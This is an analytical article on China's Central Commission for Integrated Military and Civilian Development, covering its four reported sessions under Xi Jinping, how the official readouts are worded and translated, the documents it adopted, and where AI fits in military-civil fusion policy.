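# Plenary Meetings of China's Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development and Xi Jinping's Speeches to Them

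## What the commission is and how its meetings are reported

The Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development is a Chinese Communist Party body that directs the sharing of technology, industry, people and infrastructure between China's civilian economy and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The party's leaders created it in January 2017 and made Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, its head. It meets in private. State media reported four sessions chaired by Xi, in June and September 2017 and in March and October 2018. Most of what outsiders know about Xi's instructions to the commission comes from the official summaries of those sessions.

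### Military-civil fusion

The commission oversees a policy called *junmin ronghe* in Chinese, usually translated as military-civil fusion (MCF). Official English texts also translate it as "integrated military and civilian development" and "civil-military integration". Audrey Fritz, in CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, defines it as an effort to fuse the country's military and civilian industrial and scientific resources to benefit both the economy and the armed forces. Technology is supposed to move in both directions. Ryan Martinson's *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026) gives an example of civilian technology adapted for military use. In 2016 a marine science laboratory in Qingdao set up a joint laboratory with the PLA Navy's Submarine Academy, and its members fitted underwater gliders, slow unmanned craft that oceanographers use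 to survey the sea, with acoustic sensors for anti-submarine warfare. BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, began as a military programme, but Chinese farmers now sow maize with seed drills that steer by it.

China's reasons for pursuing military-civil fusion (MCF) largely concern money and the sources of new technology. As Lafferty explains in *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, Chinese strategists concluded from the 1991 Gulf War that technology decides modern wars, and official statements have repeatedly warned that the defence budget cannot pay for all of it. Chinese analysts claim that over 80 percent of the technologies in leading military powers' equipment also have civilian uses. Yet China's military and civilian researchers worked in separate, closed systems, sometimes with separate grants for much the same work. MCF is meant to open those systems to each other.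 The government applied the same reasoning in its national AI plan of July 2017, which promoted MCF as a way to bring corporate and civilian advances into national defence.

Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, called for a Chinese path of military-civil fusion (MCF) in a report to the 2007 party congress. In March 2015, Xi announced at a meeting with the PLA's delegates to the national legislature that MCF would be elevated to a national strategy. According to Lafferty, the Politburo, the party's council of some 25 senior leaders, ratified this a year later.

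### The decision of January 2017

Before 2017, nobody really ran the national strategy. According to Lafferty, the highest government unit devoted solely to the policy was a department inside the industry ministry, which had no power over the higher-ranking agencies that managed the institutions it was supposed to bring together. A 2010 policy document left at least 20 institutions responsible for managing MCF in weapons research and production. A coordinating group that started work in 2012 included officials from 23 military and civilian departments, but they all had the same rank, so none of them could settle a dispute.

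The Politburo set up the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development on 22 January 2017. Xinhua's announcement, *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017), lists its three tasks on major military-civil fusion (MCF) issues as decision-making, deliberation and coordination. The commission is one of several party bodies of this type. When the Politburo reviewed regulations for these bodies in June 2025, it described them as a means to strengthen the central leadership's control over major initiatives, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025). The commission does not build or buy anything itself. It outranks ministries, military departments and provinces, and makes decisions that they are supposed to carry out.

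The commission reports to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the inner group that then had seven members. Xi leads both, so this is less of a check than it may sound. The reporting line does establish the commission's rank, since it answers to the party's top leadership and not to any ministry.

The January announcement did not name the commission's first deputy heads, but their names were public by the first session in June: Premier Li Keqiang, Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli, and Liu Yunshan, who ran the party's Secretariat. All three sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, so with Xi, the commission's leaders made up four of the Standing Committee's seven members. Lafferty also lists among the original members the two vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party commands the PLA.

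The commission's office, its permanent staff, prepares meetings and follows up on decisions. Zhang Gaoli was its first head. Lafferty, citing the *South China Morning Post*, notes that a lower-ranking official would normally hold such a job. Xu Guangyu, a retired PLA academic quoted in CCAS's *China-Internal*, thought Zhang suitable because he already oversaw the economy. The office took some months to start working. Zhao (2017), in *Call to merge civil and military work*, reported that the June session approved rules of conduct for the commission and the office, and took this as a sign that both could now function.

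A call for exhibits, *关于征集“第四届军民融合发展高技术装备成果展览暨论坛活动”参展项目的通知* (2018), shows how one of the commission's decisions was followed up. In March 2018 the commission adopted a work plan for the year. Citing that plan, its office joined the military's equipment department, several ministries and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in organising a Beijing exhibition of advanced materials, manufacturing and new energy technology, where private firms and universities could show their products to military buyers.

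Writing after the commission's first three sessions, Lafferty considered it a credible way to overcome some of the old obstacles, but not a complete solution. Local officials and companies still had their own interests, and the party leadership seemed to expect compliance without admitting it.

### Two first sessions and two second sessions

Two of the commission's meetings, a year apart, are both called "the second session". The party holds a congress every five years, and its central bodies then take the new congress's number and restart their count of sessions. The 19th congress met in October 2017, between the commission's second and third sessions overall, so the count restarted with the third.

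| Date | Official number | Running count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2017 | First plenary session | 1 |
| 22 September 2017 | Second plenary session | 2 |
| 2 March 2018 | First plenary session of the 19th commission | 3 |
| 15 October 2018 | Second meeting of the 19th commission | 4 |

English-language coverage makes this worse. Xinhua's *Xi stresses military-civilian integration in new era* (2018), the English report of the March session, calls it "a plenary session" without giving a number. An article by the analyst Lorand Laskai describes the session differently in its English and Chinese versions. The English version, China Brief's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies*, says Xi chaired the commission's third meeting on 2 March. The Chinese translation in a Taiwanese military journal, Laskai (2018), *中共「軍民融合」的國防產業*, says he chaired the first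 plenary session of the 19th commission. Both descriptions are right, so only the date reliably identifies the session.

Other party commissions number their meetings in the same way. In May 2023, after the 20th congress, Xi chaired what the official report, *习近平主持召开二十届中央财经委员会第一次会议*, calls the first meeting of the 20th Central Financial and Economic Commission, although that body had existed for years. A meeting of the MCF commission after October 2022 would presumably be numbered the same way. The numbers also provide a rough check on whether the record is complete. The March and October 2018 meetings are numbered consecutively, so an unreported meeting between them is unlikely, but there is no such check for the period after October 2018.

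### How to read a readout

After a meeting, Xinhua issues a readout, an official summary that newspapers and broadcasters then carry. It is neither a transcript nor a set of minutes, and its wording follows conventions that are easy to miss in translation.

The most important convention is the distinction between what Xi said and what "the meeting" said. The full Chinese readout of October 2018, Xinhua's *强化责任担当狠抓贯彻落实 加快推动军民融合深度发展* (2018), mentions that Xi gave an "important speech", but attributes only one sentence to him, made up of six short phrases on responsibility, implementation, the rule of law and so on. It attributes everything after that to "the meeting", using the verbs "held", "stressed", "pointed out" and "required". Those paragraphs may well contain parts of Xi's speech, since he chaired the meeting and nothing in them would have appeared against his wishes. But they state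 the commission's collective position, so quoting them as Xi's own words is a guess.

How much of each report is attributed to Xi varies by session. In March 2018 Xinhua attributed a short passage to him and the rest to the meeting or to a statement released afterwards. The June 2017 report gave Xi as the speaker throughout, including for the list of priority areas, which CGTN's *China names key areas of military-civilian integration* (2017) also attributes to him. The evidence of what Xi personally said is therefore much firmer for the first session than for the fourth.

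"Adopted" translates *shenyi tongguo* ("reviewed and adopted"), which means that the commission approved a document, not that the document became law. Passing laws is formally the legislature's job. In August 2018 another commission under Xi, the one for law-based governance, adopted its own working rules and its plan for the year but only "reviewed" two draft laws on the courts and the prosecutors' offices, according to Xinhua's *加强党对全面依法治国的集中统一领导 更好发挥法治固根本稳预期利长远的保障作用*. The MCF commission mostly adopts plans and "Opinions", a type of document that gives officials binding guidance without being a law. English reports often call Opinions simply "guidelines".

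A text adopted at a meeting may be released later or not at all. Lafferty lists Opinions on MCF in the defence science and technology industry among the business of the September 2017 session, and Martinson dates their release to November.

Translation also affects how the meetings are reported. Xinhua's *习近平:加快推动军民融合深度发展* (2018) sets a shorter English text about the October 2018 meeting beside the matching Chinese lines. The English omits several demands in the full Chinese readout, including lower entry thresholds for companies, quicker staffing of the policy's working bodies, and wider use of Chinese-made technology and products. The last of these is important in a policy about military technology. The English also replaces the impersonal "the meeting stressed" with "attendees of the meeting stressed" or "the participants also called for", which makes the meeting sound like a discussion.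 The Chinese text does not indicate who spoke, or whether anyone besides Xi did.

The English report of March 2018 says MCF became a national strategy "at" the 18th party congress, which was in November 2012. The Chinese explanation in China Daily's *军民融合战略 the strategy of military-civilian integration* (2019) says the leadership took that step "since" the congress, which fits March 2015. Someone who read only the English report would date the decision more than two years too early.

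Another version of Xi's June 2017 speech was prepared for a book and later posted online as China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017). It uses "we should" and "we must" throughout, as a speech would, but it looks much more like Xinhua's original summary in better English than like a transcript. A footnote labels it "main points", and its opening is very close to that of Xinhua's report, *Xi urges efforts to boost integrated military and civilian development* (2017). Xinhua described MCF as "a major achievement of China's long-term exploration", and the book describes it as "a major result of China's long-term endeavor".

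The book version also leaves out who attended and which documents the commission adopted. It calls the commission the "Central Commission for Civil-Military Integration" and describes one of the priority areas, which CGTN had called "socialization of the support system for the military", as the outsourcing of military logistical support. The book's wording for that area is clearly better, but someone comparing the two texts could easily mistake it for a change of policy.

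These differences are all between published texts, but the harder problem is material that appears in none of them. Martinson gives an unusually good example. In July 2013 Xi spoke to the Politburo about making China a maritime power, and Xinhua published a summary that became a standard reference for foreign analysts. Staff at Xiamen University then put the full speech online by mistake. In it Xi called on China to "accelerate the pace of naval modernization". The summary omitted this, so a reader who relied on it could have concluded that the maritime strategy had no naval component.

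This is one case from a different forum, so it does not show that Xinhua cuts every summary in the same way. But the missing line was the military one, and half of the commission's subject is military. Martinson goes on to doubt the value of almost every authoritative party document, which seems too strong for the commission's readouts, since his example shows only that Xinhua left something out, not that it made anything up. What Xinhua printed is still decent evidence of what the leadership wanted officials to hear. The absence of a topic, whether a weapon, a company or a technology such as AI, is very weak evidence that nobody raised it. Xinhua even acknowledged one such gap in its Chinese readout of October 2018, writing near the end that the meeting "also studied other matters".

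## What Xi demanded at the four reported sessions

The commission adopted about a dozen documents at its four reported sessions. The table lists them, along with the senior leaders whom state media named as present. Each leader is identified as a deputy head in at least one of the four reports.

| Session | Deputy heads present | Documents adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2017 | Li Keqiang, Liu Yunshan, Zhang Gaoli | Rules of conduct for the commission and its office; plan for the commission's near-term work; guidelines for setting up local MCF departments |
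| 22 September 2017 | Li Keqiang, Liu Yunshan, Zhang Gaoli | Five-year plan for the defence science and technology industry (2016–20); Opinions on promoting MCF in that industry; Implementation Opinions on MCF in military logistics (2016–20); Measures on defence requirements in economic projects closely linked to defence (draft) |
| 2 March 2018 | Li Keqiang, Zhang Gaoli, Wang Huning | Guideline on MCF; the commission's work plan for 2018; plan for national MCF innovation demonstration zones, with a list of zones |
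| 15 October 2018 | Wang Huning, Han Zheng | Opinions on Strengthening the Rule of Law in MCF Development |

Only the October 2018 entry translates a title directly from Xinhua's full Chinese readout. The September 2017 titles follow the English translations in *promoting civil–military collaboration*, a short digest of the session. The June 2017 and March 2018 entries are descriptions from English news reports, not official titles, and the March ones are somewhat unclear. Xinhua treated the plan for the demonstration zones and the list of zones as one item, while *Civil-military integration will deepen* (Zhao 2018) counted them separately. Both call the main document a "guideline" or "guidelines", which could mean Opinions, as it did in October 2018, or a weightier document, such as a long-term strategy.

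Xi himself confirmed part of the March list. Ten days after the session, he told the PLA's delegates to the national legislature that the meeting had approved guidelines for MCF and the focus of work for 2018, according to Ulrich's *China's Political Season*.

The March report calls the three men beside Xi "senior leaders" rather than deputy heads. Li and Zhang were deputy heads in 2017, and Wang was one by October 2018. The October report doesn't name Li, but that alone doesn't show he had lost the post.

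### June 2017

Xi's speech to the first session was largely about who should be in charge. The version that China Daily posted, which also appears in *The Governance of China*, the official collection of Xi's speeches, describes centralised and unified leadership as "of the utmost importance". Xi wanted one overall plan for the shared use of infrastructure, key facilities and resources. He wanted the plan to lead to an "integrated national strategic system and capability", the official term for what MCF is meant to produce.

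Xi also wanted this control to reach the provinces. He told each province to speed up creating a leading office for MCF, and the session adopted guidelines for doing so. Without such offices, the commission would have had to rely on local officials with other duties and loyalties. Xi seems to have expected resistance. He told officials to challenge vested interests and to "move the cheese", meaning to take away benefits that people had become used to. He also asked for strict supervision of the results, with assessment systems and standards that did not yet exist.

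Xi's other big demand was to let more companies into defence work. He called for officials to dismantle barriers and reduce "access thresholds". One such threshold is the permit companies need to develop or make the weapons and equipment on an official list. The government had already cut that list by nearly two-thirds in 2015, so Xi was asking officials to continue work that began before the commission existed.

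In the published speech, Xi invites "more competent enterprises" to take part but never uses the word "private". Zhao reported that Xi pledged to open more of the defence sector to private enterprises and remove the obstacles they faced. This is plausible, since state-owned contractors dominated the industry and private firms are the obvious beneficiaries of lower thresholds. But the official wording could equally cover state-owned companies from outside the arms industry.

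Xi named six priority areas:

- infrastructure
- the defence science and technology industry
- weapons and equipment procurement
- personnel training
- the outsourcing of military logistics
- mobilisation for national defence

Most of these concern how the military builds and buys things and how it is staffed, and none is a particular technology. Xi also asked for faster work on laws and for pilot projects to test new approaches. The commission returned to both in 2018.

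### September 2017

The second session dealt mainly with the defence industry and military logistics. It is harder to tell what Xi himself said there, because the reports differ in what they attribute to him. Xinhua's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (2017) credits him only with a call for stronger reform, innovation and resource integration, and attributes nearly everything else to a statement released after the meeting.

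*Xi: Defense industry's reforms key* (Zhao, 2017) attributes more to Xi. It reports that he called the defence industry one of the pillars of MCF and told it to "merge itself deeply into the country's social and economic systems". Xinhua reports a similar point about the industry's importance, but attributes it to the statement. Zhao and the digest both report that Xi asked for systematic thinking, so he probably did. The more concrete demands are safer to attribute to the meeting than to Xi.

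At the meeting, the commission called for China to make core defence products independently and own the key technologies. Zhao's report describes this as defence companies ensuring that the PLA's key equipment is developed at home. The commission also called for fair competition and fewer institutional barriers. So it wanted the defence industry to open up to other Chinese suppliers while relying less on foreign ones. The digest also lists demands to restructure military research, share capital, information, talent and equipment, and work together on very large science projects.

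On logistics, Xinhua reported that the military must give up its traditional mindset of building a closed system. Zhao explains that in practice the PLA would open its supply network further to outside companies and use China's delivery and internet industries. Elsa Kania's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019) gives the example of leading e-commerce companies providing the PLA Air Force with drones for logistics. The meeting also asked the military to use its strengths in storage, medicine and emergency rescue to serve the public.

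The meeting made it a priority for major infrastructure projects to meet defence requirements, and one of the documents it adopted covered the same subject. It also called for research towards a reform plan for MCF as a whole. That call came eight months after the commission's creation, which suggests that the leadership had decided who would run the policy well before it decided how to reform the system.

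### March 2018

The third session followed the party's 19th congress, and Xi's reported remarks were mostly about carrying out the congress's line. According to Xinhua, he said the congress had called for firm resolve in implementing the MCF strategy, deeper integration, and building the integrated national strategic system and capabilities. The English report attributes no specific reform to him.

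Foreign coverage made Xi sound more specific. Asia Times reported that his speech stressed the role of private companies in developing the defence industry and the priority of making China a leader in technological innovation. Xinhua's English report doesn't mention private companies. Zhao does, but attributes the demand to the meeting rather than to Xi. The meeting called for removing institutional obstacles to private firms entering defence and to state-owned defence companies passing technology to private ones.

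The meeting's most concrete demand was for breakthroughs in arms procurement, the pricing of military products and taxation. These reforms go further than lowering entry thresholds, because a licensed company gains little if the PLA keeps buying from its usual suppliers or if the rules on prices and taxes favour them. Neither report explains how prices or taxes should change, so it is unclear what the commission had decided to do.

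The meeting also called for full efforts to "complete all tasks in 2018", the closest thing to a deadline in the reports of the four sessions.

The commission meant the demonstration zones to try out reforms on a small scale, look for ways around institutional obstacles, and set an example for other places. Xi had asked for pilot projects nine months earlier, so this is one of the few cases where a demand at one session visibly led to a plan adopted at a later one.

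### October 2018

In the one sentence attributed to him, Xi told officials to take responsibility, ensure implementation, raise the standard of the rule of law, deepen structural reform, promote joint innovation in science and technology, and speed up military-civil fusion. The demands attributed to the meeting as a whole were more detailed than those from any other session.

Many of the demands concerned law. The meeting wanted legislation to cover all key areas of MCF as soon as possible, and it wanted officials to revise or abolish rules that no longer suited practice and to consider issues, make decisions and carry out their work within the law. The commission could already give orders to ministries, but a private company can't easily rely on an internal party instruction when a buyer refuses to pay or an official refuses a permit. The readout itself links legislation to the protection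 of rights, which the meeting wanted at every stage from lawmaking to the courts.

Xinhua's Chinese text then reports demands for sharp cuts in the number of approvals and for better procedures for payments, tax refunds and company qualifications. It includes the call to lower entry thresholds and institutional costs twice, in consecutive paragraphs and in nearly identical words. The meeting also called for competitive procurement, an "orderly" opening of state-owned arms companies and a higher proportion of civilian and private firms among the competitors. Xinhua's official English report, *President Xi urges deeper military-civilian integration* (2018), includes only the last three of these demands. Neither version gives a target for the proportion of private firms.

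On technology, the meeting called for using major state projects to concentrate the best teams on key technologies and achieve breakthroughs early, assuming "the most complex and most difficult" conditions. It also called for developers to rely more on Chinese products, use them at scale and keep improving them through use. This is sensible because new domestic technology often isn't good enough to attract the buyers it needs in order to improve.

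These demands are in some tension. Competitive procurement lets buyers choose among rival suppliers, while under the plan for major projects the party's central leadership directs people, money and materials to chosen goals. A government can do both, for example by holding tenders for ordinary equipment and reserving central direction for a few strategic projects. But the readout doesn't make that distinction, and a ministry could have cited it in support of either approach.

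### Artificial intelligence and other technologies

AI does not appear in any of these reports. This finding is firm for October 2018, where it comes from the full Chinese readout, but less certain for March 2018, where it rests on the English reports by Xinhua and Zhao.

The reports become less specific about technology over time. In June 2017 Xi listed oceans, outer space, cyberspace, biology and new energy as fields that serve both military and civilian purposes. He wanted planners to design infrastructure in these fields for both kinds of user from the start. The September meeting named cloud computing, big data and the Internet of Things (networks of connected sensors and devices), but only as ways to make military logistics more efficient. The English report of March 2018 mentions only "other emerging areas" at the end of a list. The October readout refers to "key core technologies"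 without naming any.

The omission of AI in September is the most interesting, because the government's national AI plan was only two months old and the leadership was plainly thinking about AI. Big data and cloud computing are also closely related to AI, since they supply the data and computing power it needs. But the September session was about the defence industry and logistics, and its statement named technologies for a narrow practical purpose. It would be a stretch to infer from it either a hidden AI programme or a lack of interest in AI on the commission's part.

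Foreign analysts have connected the commission with AI much more directly. Laskai's April 2018 article opens with the March session and soon moves on to AI, quantum communication and robotics. It presents these as areas of China's wider effort to become a science and technology power, and cites an article from August 2017, months before the session. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the commission had discussed all three.

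Kania writes that the commission provided "top-level design" for MCF, and that new plans since its creation had highlighted emerging technologies. Kania's example is a science and technology plan released in August 2017, which prioritized biology, AI and quantum technology. CSET's English translation, *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, describes the plan's aim as breaking down the separation between military and civilian research. The plan cites the "strategic deployments" of the party's Central Committee, the government and the Central Military Commission. It isn't among the documents that the MCF commission reportedly adopted. The commission may still have influenced the plan, but the fact that the plan came after the commission's creation isn't enough to show that.

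Kania's evidence that AI was part of MCF in practice is better than the evidence from the sessions. It includes a laboratory that the internet company Baidu ran jointly with a state-owned defence electronics group to apply AI, big data and cloud computing to military command. Tianjin also had an AI centre for MCF, set up in partnership with the PLA's Academy of Military Science. But Kania found that some of China's leading technology companies seemed less involved in defence work than one might expect from the American example.

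So AI was part of the policy the commission oversaw, but the reports contain no instruction from Xi to the commission specifically about AI. He has been more explicit with other audiences. In July 2026 he told the Politburo to strengthen the military use of unmanned intelligent technology, according to CCTV News's *强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026).

### The demands that recur

The most persistent demand was for lower barriers. Xi made it in June 2017, and each of the next three meetings repeated it. Calls for better laws appear in June 2017 and at both 2018 sessions.

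The repetition shows that the leadership didn't regard the work as finished. Officials may still have made progress, since Xi would have had reason to repeat a demand they had only partly met. Party documents also repeat approved phrases out of habit. A demand's second or third appearance is therefore less informative than a change in its wording.

The wording on barriers changed. In June 2017 Xi spoke of access thresholds in general, while the October 2018 meeting dealt with late stages of the process, such as payments and tax refunds. Since a company only worries about getting paid once it has a contract, the change may mean that some private firms had gained access and then run into new problems. It may also mean that the commission's office had simply had time to collect complaints. The readouts contain no figures for licences, contracts or private suppliers, so we can't tell from them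 which explanation is right.

In June 2017 Xi told the provinces to speed up the creation of their local offices. The October 2018 meeting still called for faster work on the policy's working bodies, so that their structures, functions and staff would all be in place. This is decent evidence of a delay in at least some places, but it doesn't show how many.

In reports from June 2017, September 2017 and March 2018, Zhao writes that state-owned contractors "still dominate" the development and production of the PLA's weapons. The sentence is almost identical each time, so it is probably standard background text and not a fresh assessment of progress.

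Qi Haotian wrote in *总体国家安全能力的生产方式变革* (2019) that MCF had achievements to be proud of but had also met many delays and obstacles. Qi taught at Peking University and strongly supported the policy, which makes the admission of problems more credible.

In 2017 CGTN quoted a Chinese fund manager's report that predicted "earthshaking changes" in the military industry within three to five years. *Can "China Model" Compete?* (Lim, 2021) used a dataset built from policy documents to assess MCF's results. It concluded that MCF was still far short of the original hopes for competition and cooperation between defence and private companies, and that its prospects for improving technology remained unclear.

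## What the approved documents say and which were published

Of the documents the commission adopted, the Opinions on MCF in the defence science and technology industry have the fullest public record. The commission approved them on 22 September 2017. The General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued them about ten weeks later, according to Yicai Global's *State Council Calls for Private Investment to Help Defense Companies Carry Out*. Because the General Office issued them, someone searching only for texts in the commission's own name would miss them.

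The rules of conduct for the commission and its office, the plan for near-term work, and the 2018 work plan are internal working papers. The guidelines on local MCF departments also deal with the party's own organisation, but they had visible results. According to Martinson, every province then created an MCF commission, with an office to carry out its directives.

The session reports give a title or short description of the remaining documents and very little about their contents. These documents include the five-year plan for the defence industry, the Opinions on military logistics, the plan for demonstration zones, and the measures on defence requirements in economic projects. The commission adopted the measures as a draft, so officials may have changed them later. Shandong province's later five-year plan names a zone in Qingdao that Martinson mentions, but that doesn't prove the zone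 was on the list the commission approved.

The main document of March 2018 is the most important in this group. If it was a strategic outline for MCF as a whole, it would have set the direction for the narrower plans. The best guide to the October 2018 Opinions on the rule of law is the set of legal demands made at the meeting on the same day. The Opinions probably covered the same subjects, but this is an inference from the readout.

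### The defence industry Opinions

Martinson dates the Opinions to November 2017, while the official English summary by China's State Council (2017) gives 4 December. Officials probably signed them in November and published them in December.

At a press conference that December, Long Hongshan, chief engineer of the defence industry regulator, listed four things China had too little of. According to Laskai's China Brief article *In Drive for Tech Independence, Xi Doubles Down on Civil-Military Fusion*, they were top-level planning, opening of the arms industry, sharing of military resources and information, and transfer of defence technology to civilian use. The Opinions deal mostly with the last three. Xinhua's *China to allow more private capital in military industry* (2017) translates their guiding principle as "being led by the state and operated by the market".

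The measure on ownership attracted the most press attention. The Opinions let private investors take part in joint-stock reform, which turns a state enterprise into a company whose shares others can buy. The Opinions also encouraged eligible arms companies to list on the stock market or move assets into listed companies. Laskai reports that they called for "survival of the fittest" among the state-owned arms groups and for numerical indicators of how open those groups were.

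The state kept control in several ways. The Opinions excluded strategic weapons and some other special fields from private investment, and Yicai Global reports that investors in other fields had to comply with national security guidelines. The government would also look into a "special management" share for the state. Such shares let a government veto major decisions in companies where it owns only a small stake.

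Private investment also does not necessarily bring private competition. A fund that buys a minority stake in a state-owned arms group gives the group money, but the PLA still has the same supplier. New companies can win orders only if the government changes the rules on who may develop and make weapons.

The Opinions dealt with those rules separately, calling for fewer production permits and simpler procedures for companies entering and leaving the field. Shi Haiming, of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Hu (2017), in *More military technologies targeted for civilian sector to boost economy*, that officials would replace approval before entry with review afterwards, except in work linked to strategic weapons. A company could then start sooner and spend less before its first contract, but it would risk failing a review after it had invested.

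Shi, who was at a military university, predicted within days of publication that the new system would lower the threshold for private companies and make the process more transparent. CSET's *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises into*, a translation of a 2014 document, describes several types of permits and certifications that private companies needed to bid for military contracts, depending on how secret and sensitive the work was. Removing one permit would do little to help a company that still needed another.

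The direction of the reform wasn't new either. A 2012 document, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on Encouraging and Channeling Private Capital into the Defense Science*, had already set out how private companies and investors could take part in the defence industry and the limits on their participation. Grevatt's *China launches ‘deregulation trial’ for private sector defence contractors* reports a further round of reforms after the 2017 Opinions, in line with the five-year plan for 2021–25.

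The Opinions called for military and civilian users to share research labs, innovation centres, test facilities and technical standards, and for a mechanism through which the two sides could develop technology together. These measures were meant to put idle resources to use. Hu reports that Jiang Luming, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, said in 2016 that about 290,000 defence intellectual property rights were unused because the military and civilian industries had been separate.

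Transfer in the other direction, from arms makers to civilian markets, was further along. Long said that 70 percent of what China's military companies made was already for civilian purposes, so an arms company's large civilian output isn't by itself a sign that the Opinions worked.

The summary of the Opinions by China's State Council names space, cyberspace and the ocean as the key fields for MCF, with examples such as heavy-lift rockets, space nuclear facilities, cybersecurity and deep-sea exploration. It doesn't mention AI, though the full Opinions may. According to Martinson, the national five-year plan of March 2016, which predates the commission, had already singled out the same three fields for major MCF projects.

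### The special plan for science and technology

The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for Science and Technology MCF, also from 2017, is easy to confuse with the documents adopted that September. It and the defence industry plan that the commission adopted both cover 2016–20, and their Chinese titles share several words. But the defence industry plan is about the arms industry, while the special plan is about research funding, access to equipment, and the transfer of results between military and civilian institutions. CSET translated the opening part of the special plan into English.

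| Document | Date | Reported as adopted by the commission? | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special plan for science and technology MCF | Issued April 2017 | No | "Intelligent unmanned" technology and brain-inspired research |
| National AI plan | Issued July 2017 | No | The subject of the plan, with one task on MCF |
| Defence industry five-year plan | Adopted September 2017 | Yes | No mention in the session reports |
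| Opinions on MCF in the defence industry | Adopted September 2017, published December | Yes | No mention in the official English summary |

Martinson dates the special plan to April 2017, while Kania dates it to August. The source link in CSET's translation leads to an August 2017 folder on the science ministry's website, so the ministry probably posted the plan some months after it was issued. The April date would place the plan before the commission's first session in June.

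The plan's Chinese text names no issuing body, but it puts the civilian and military science authorities jointly in charge of carrying out the plan. This and the file's location suggest that the science ministry and its military counterpart issued it together.

The Chinese text places the organisation of scientific MCF "under the overall guidance" of the commission, which it names. If the April date is right, the text refers to a body that existed but had not yet held its first session.

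It said scientific MCF lacked top-level design, departments didn't coordinate, and the criteria for rewarding technology transfer were unclear. It set 16 tasks to fix this by 2020, including a dedicated fund for basic research with defence uses, a national platform where military and civilian institutions could publish their results, and a system for declassifying defence technology. Managers of state laboratories and military test sites would publish lists of the facilities that outsiders could use. Owners and users of arms industry facilities open to the public would mostly negotiate their own terms.

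That last provision is sensible, since a laboratory has little reason to lend out expensive equipment for free. But it also lets a reluctant owner list a facility and then quote a price nobody will pay.

The plan also encouraged international cooperation, including research centres abroad and joint laboratories with countries strong in the relevant fields. Foreign governments worried about MCF would have been at least as interested in this part as in the technology list.

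The plan is less explicit about AI than Kania's summary of it, and the Chinese text doesn't contain the term "artificial intelligence". It puts "intelligent unmanned" technology first among the fields it lists for high-risk, potentially disruptive research, alongside quantum technology, advanced electronics, new materials and several others. It also proposes major projects on brain science and brain-inspired research, which tries to build computing systems on principles taken from the brain. Kania's reading is fair, since an intelligent unmanned vehicle would need some form of AI, but in the plan AI is only one part of a long list and has no programme of its own.

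### The national AI plan

The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 is much more direct and makes strengthening MCF in AI one of its main tasks. It calls for research institutes, universities, companies and arms makers to coordinate regularly, and for AI technology to move between military and civilian users in both directions. It names command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment as military uses. It also calls for civilian research teams to join major defence AI projects, and for both sides to share technical standards and research platforms.

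These passages fit the commission's purpose very well, and Li Keqiang led the State Council while serving as a deputy head of the commission, so the two bodies very likely knew about each other's work. But the plan came out between the commission's first two sessions, and neither session reportedly adopted it.

The commission is not needed to explain its section on MCF either. China Brief notes that nearly every major strategic initiative under Xi, such as the 2015 industrial plan Made in China 2025, had included MCF. By 2017, officials drafting a national technology plan would have included it as a matter of course.

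### The promised legislation

In February 2018 the party's central leadership, the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly issued an order that empowered the MCF commission to clean up old laws and regulations. The order came a week or so before the MCF commission's March session. Laskai calls it a rare, high-profile edict, and state media hailed it as a "springtime" for MCF.

A general law is harder to write than a cleanup of old rules is to carry out, and in May 2018 Lv, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, was still arguing for one. In *Improve and Perfect the Legal and Regulatory System for Military-Civilian Integration*, Lv (2018) blamed the separation of military from civilian legislation and the practice of letting each department draft rules for its own area. Lv proposed a comprehensive promotion law for MCF, with national laws for matters common to both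 sides and special laws for defence.

The proposal shows that China didn't yet have a general MCF law more than three years after Xi made the policy a national strategy. The commission was still asking for new legislation that October, so the clean-up ordered in February hadn't removed the need for it.

American officials nevertheless described MCF as a legal duty. Martinson quotes Vice-President Mike Pence, who said in October 2019 that companies in China must share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made much the same claim three months later. Neither named a law in the passages Martinson quotes, and they may have meant China's wider security legislation.

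Judging by their published summaries, the 2017 defence industry Opinions are poor evidence that companies have a general duty to hand over technology. The Opinions allow private investors to buy in, encourage arms companies to cooperate with civilian ones, and treat private companies as newcomers that need an easier way in. Lv recommended that future legislation set clear obligations for all citizens to take part in and support national defence. Even without a general duty in the Opinions, a Chinese company may not be able to comfortably refuse a request from the PLA.

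### Signs of implementation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who published a measure of civil-military integration in 2025, divides integration into four channels: research and development, technology and know-how, infrastructure, and finance. The division is useful because the official documents promised changes in all four, and a country can make progress in one while failing in another.

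Laskai found new joint research and development institutions within months of the September session. In March 2018 Tianjin University and a state rocket developer opened a laboratory that combined neuroscience, AI and aerospace. In December 2017 the cybersecurity company 360 set up an MCF innovation centre in Mianyang, home to China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. Laskai writes that 360 was following guidance from the commission's office, which makes the centre a rare case of a named project that can be traced directly to the commission. Its opening is little evidence of what it later produced.

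For technology and know-how, Laskai reports that the authorities had begun to declassify defence patents for private use. Without a count of the patents that companies went on to use, we can't tell whether this made much difference to Jiang's 290,000 unused rights. Similarly, for infrastructure, a record of who used the open laboratories would be more informative than a list of them.

The most impressive numbers are in finance, where Laskai lists seven investment funds for MCF with a combined stated size of 362 billion yuan, or about $57 billion. Two of them, a national fund for state-owned enterprises and one in the city of Foshan, account for almost 90 percent of the total. Laskai warns against reading too much into the stated sizes because how the funds spend the money matters more.

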